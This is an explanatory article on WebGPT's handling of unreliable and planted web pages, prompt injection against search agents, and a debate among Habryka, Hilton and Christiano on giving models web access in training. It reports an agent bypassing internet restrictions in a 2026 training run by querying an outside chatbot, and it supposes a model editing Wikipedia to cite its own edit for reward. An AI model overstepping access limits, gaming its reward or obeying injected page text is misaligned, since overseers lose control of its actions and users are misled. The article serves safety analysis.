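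Even a perfect debate would not settle which sources deserve trust. OpenAI had to write rules for this, though WebGPT didn't seem to learn them in much detail. Nakano and colleagues describe the rules as difficult judgement calls that they don't expect everyone to accept. They expect such decisions to matter more as systems improve, and call for cross-disciplinary research into criteria that are both practical and sound.

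### Poor pages and planted ones

WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources when it answered TruthfulQA's questions. For example, it cited one to support its false claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3 declined to comment on the same question under both sets of instructions that OpenAI tried, so web access led to a false answer with a citation in place of a harmless non-answer.

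Nakano and colleagues suspect that the cause was a difference between the training and test questions. WebGPT was trained mainly on good-faith questions from ELI5, and a search for one of TruthfulQA's superstitions is far more likely to return pages by people who believe it. They suggest training on questions chosen to mislead the model and paying close attention to how raters judge the trustworthiness of sources. WebGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA overall, so bad pages reduced the benefit of searching but didn't eliminate it.

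Those pages were bad by accident, but someone who wants an assistant to repeat a claim can also write a page for that purpose. Rewarding a model for supported claims doesn't prevent this, because a planted page can fully support the claim. The only protection comes from the search engine's ranking and what the model has learned about reliable sites. Both can fail when the page appears on a reputable site that accepts public contributions. Training on user votes might also make the model worse at judging reliability, because users in Search Arena slightly preferred community sites and social media, although Wikipedia also lets the public edit its articles.

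A web page can contain instructions as well as false claims. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone puts instructions on a page in the hope that the model will follow them instead of the user's. Search systems are exposed to this because they put the page's text in the same input as the user's question. WebGPT, for example, chooses its next command from a written summary that includes the visible part of the current page.

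Limiting what the model can do is a general but partial defence. WebGPT's browser ignored anything outside its short list of commands, so the model could not have carried out an instruction on a page to send an email or buy something. But the instruction could still have influenced which page the model opened next, which sentence it quoted or what it told the user. Developers can also train models to treat page text only as material to report on, or require the user's approval before any action with consequences. Requiring approval protects the user's accounts and money but does not make answers more accurate.

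### Should a model in training have access to the web?

WebGPT used the live web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues considered what could have gone wrong if its browser had been able to fill in forms. The model could have edited a Wikipedia article and then quoted its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. Imitation would not have taught it to do this, because no demonstrator did. But if the model ever stumbled on the behaviour, a reward model would give a high score to an answer supported by a passage from a familiar site, and reinforcement learning would make the behaviour more common.

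The WebGPT paper judged the risk of giving its model live web access to be very low. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it was far from capable of finding a way around these limits. But the paper argued that as models become more capable, developers should face a rising burden of proof that web access is safe, "even at train time". It also recommended tripwire tests, which are meant to detect early on when a model exploits its environment.

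Oliver Habryka, who works on AI safety, criticized WebGPT in an online debate about OpenAI's research. He described it as roughly reinforcement learning on the internet and called its safeguards minimal. He agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not dangerous in itself, but he objected to the direction of the work. He argued that training on the web rewards a model for acting effectively where its actions can have permanent effects and are hard to supervise, and he expected OpenAI's example to encourage others. He thought a leading laboratory should accept the disadvantages of keeping its models confined.

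Jacob Hilton, one of the leaders of the WebGPT project, had already argued that the drawbacks of confining models outweigh the benefits. He reasoned that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only very heavy restrictions would add much safety, and these would make research much more expensive. He preferred to assess the risk before each project, monitor the model, and let problems emerge while the stakes were low. He did think it was worth pausing before training models on tasks that require real effects on the world.

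Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the WebGPT paper credits with suggesting the project, went further, replying that a model clever enough to be dangerous with web access would very probably be dangerous without it. He argued that relying on confinement would therefore be unstable, because a single leak could be catastrophic. He thought it safer to get useful work from less intelligent models with more freedom to act than from more intelligent ones with less. In his view, most of the danger comes from models that optimise in ways people don't understand or that only appear to share their developers' aims, and a ban on browsing addresses neither problem. He also thought that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat its reward, the example would be very informative for researchers and do almost no direct harm.

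Christiano conceded that WebGPT might do harm by attracting more interest and investment to the field, though he didn't think this outweighed its benefits. He also thought that improving security around training was more worthwhile than a general rule against web access. Habryka answered that, regardless of Christiano's own plans, some safety plans seemed to rely on confining models that their developers couldn't fully trust.

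Much of the dispute is about whether there will be a period in which models can do serious damage online but can't yet escape from a restricted environment. Good restrictions would be valuable during such a period, but if models acquire both abilities at about the same time, restrictions mainly provide false comfort. Hilton had considered this argument and found it unpersuasive.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had got around its internet restrictions during a training run. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent's task on 20 September was to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Exame's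 *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the agent never identified the author and that the pause lasted 11 days.

The incident supports both sides of the argument. It exposed a gap in the controls without reported damage, which is the kind of lesson Christiano had hoped for. But the agent was working on a search task much like WebGPT's, and OpenAI said the reward already penalised what it did, so a correct reward had not been enough to prevent it.

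OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company as saying that the responsible course is to train frontier models "with no internet access". This is close to what Habryka had asked for, at least during training. OpenAI admits that future models may find other gaps. Barring live access need not mean giving up search training, since the agents that Coelho and colleagues trained on a fixed copy of the web also improved on live searches.
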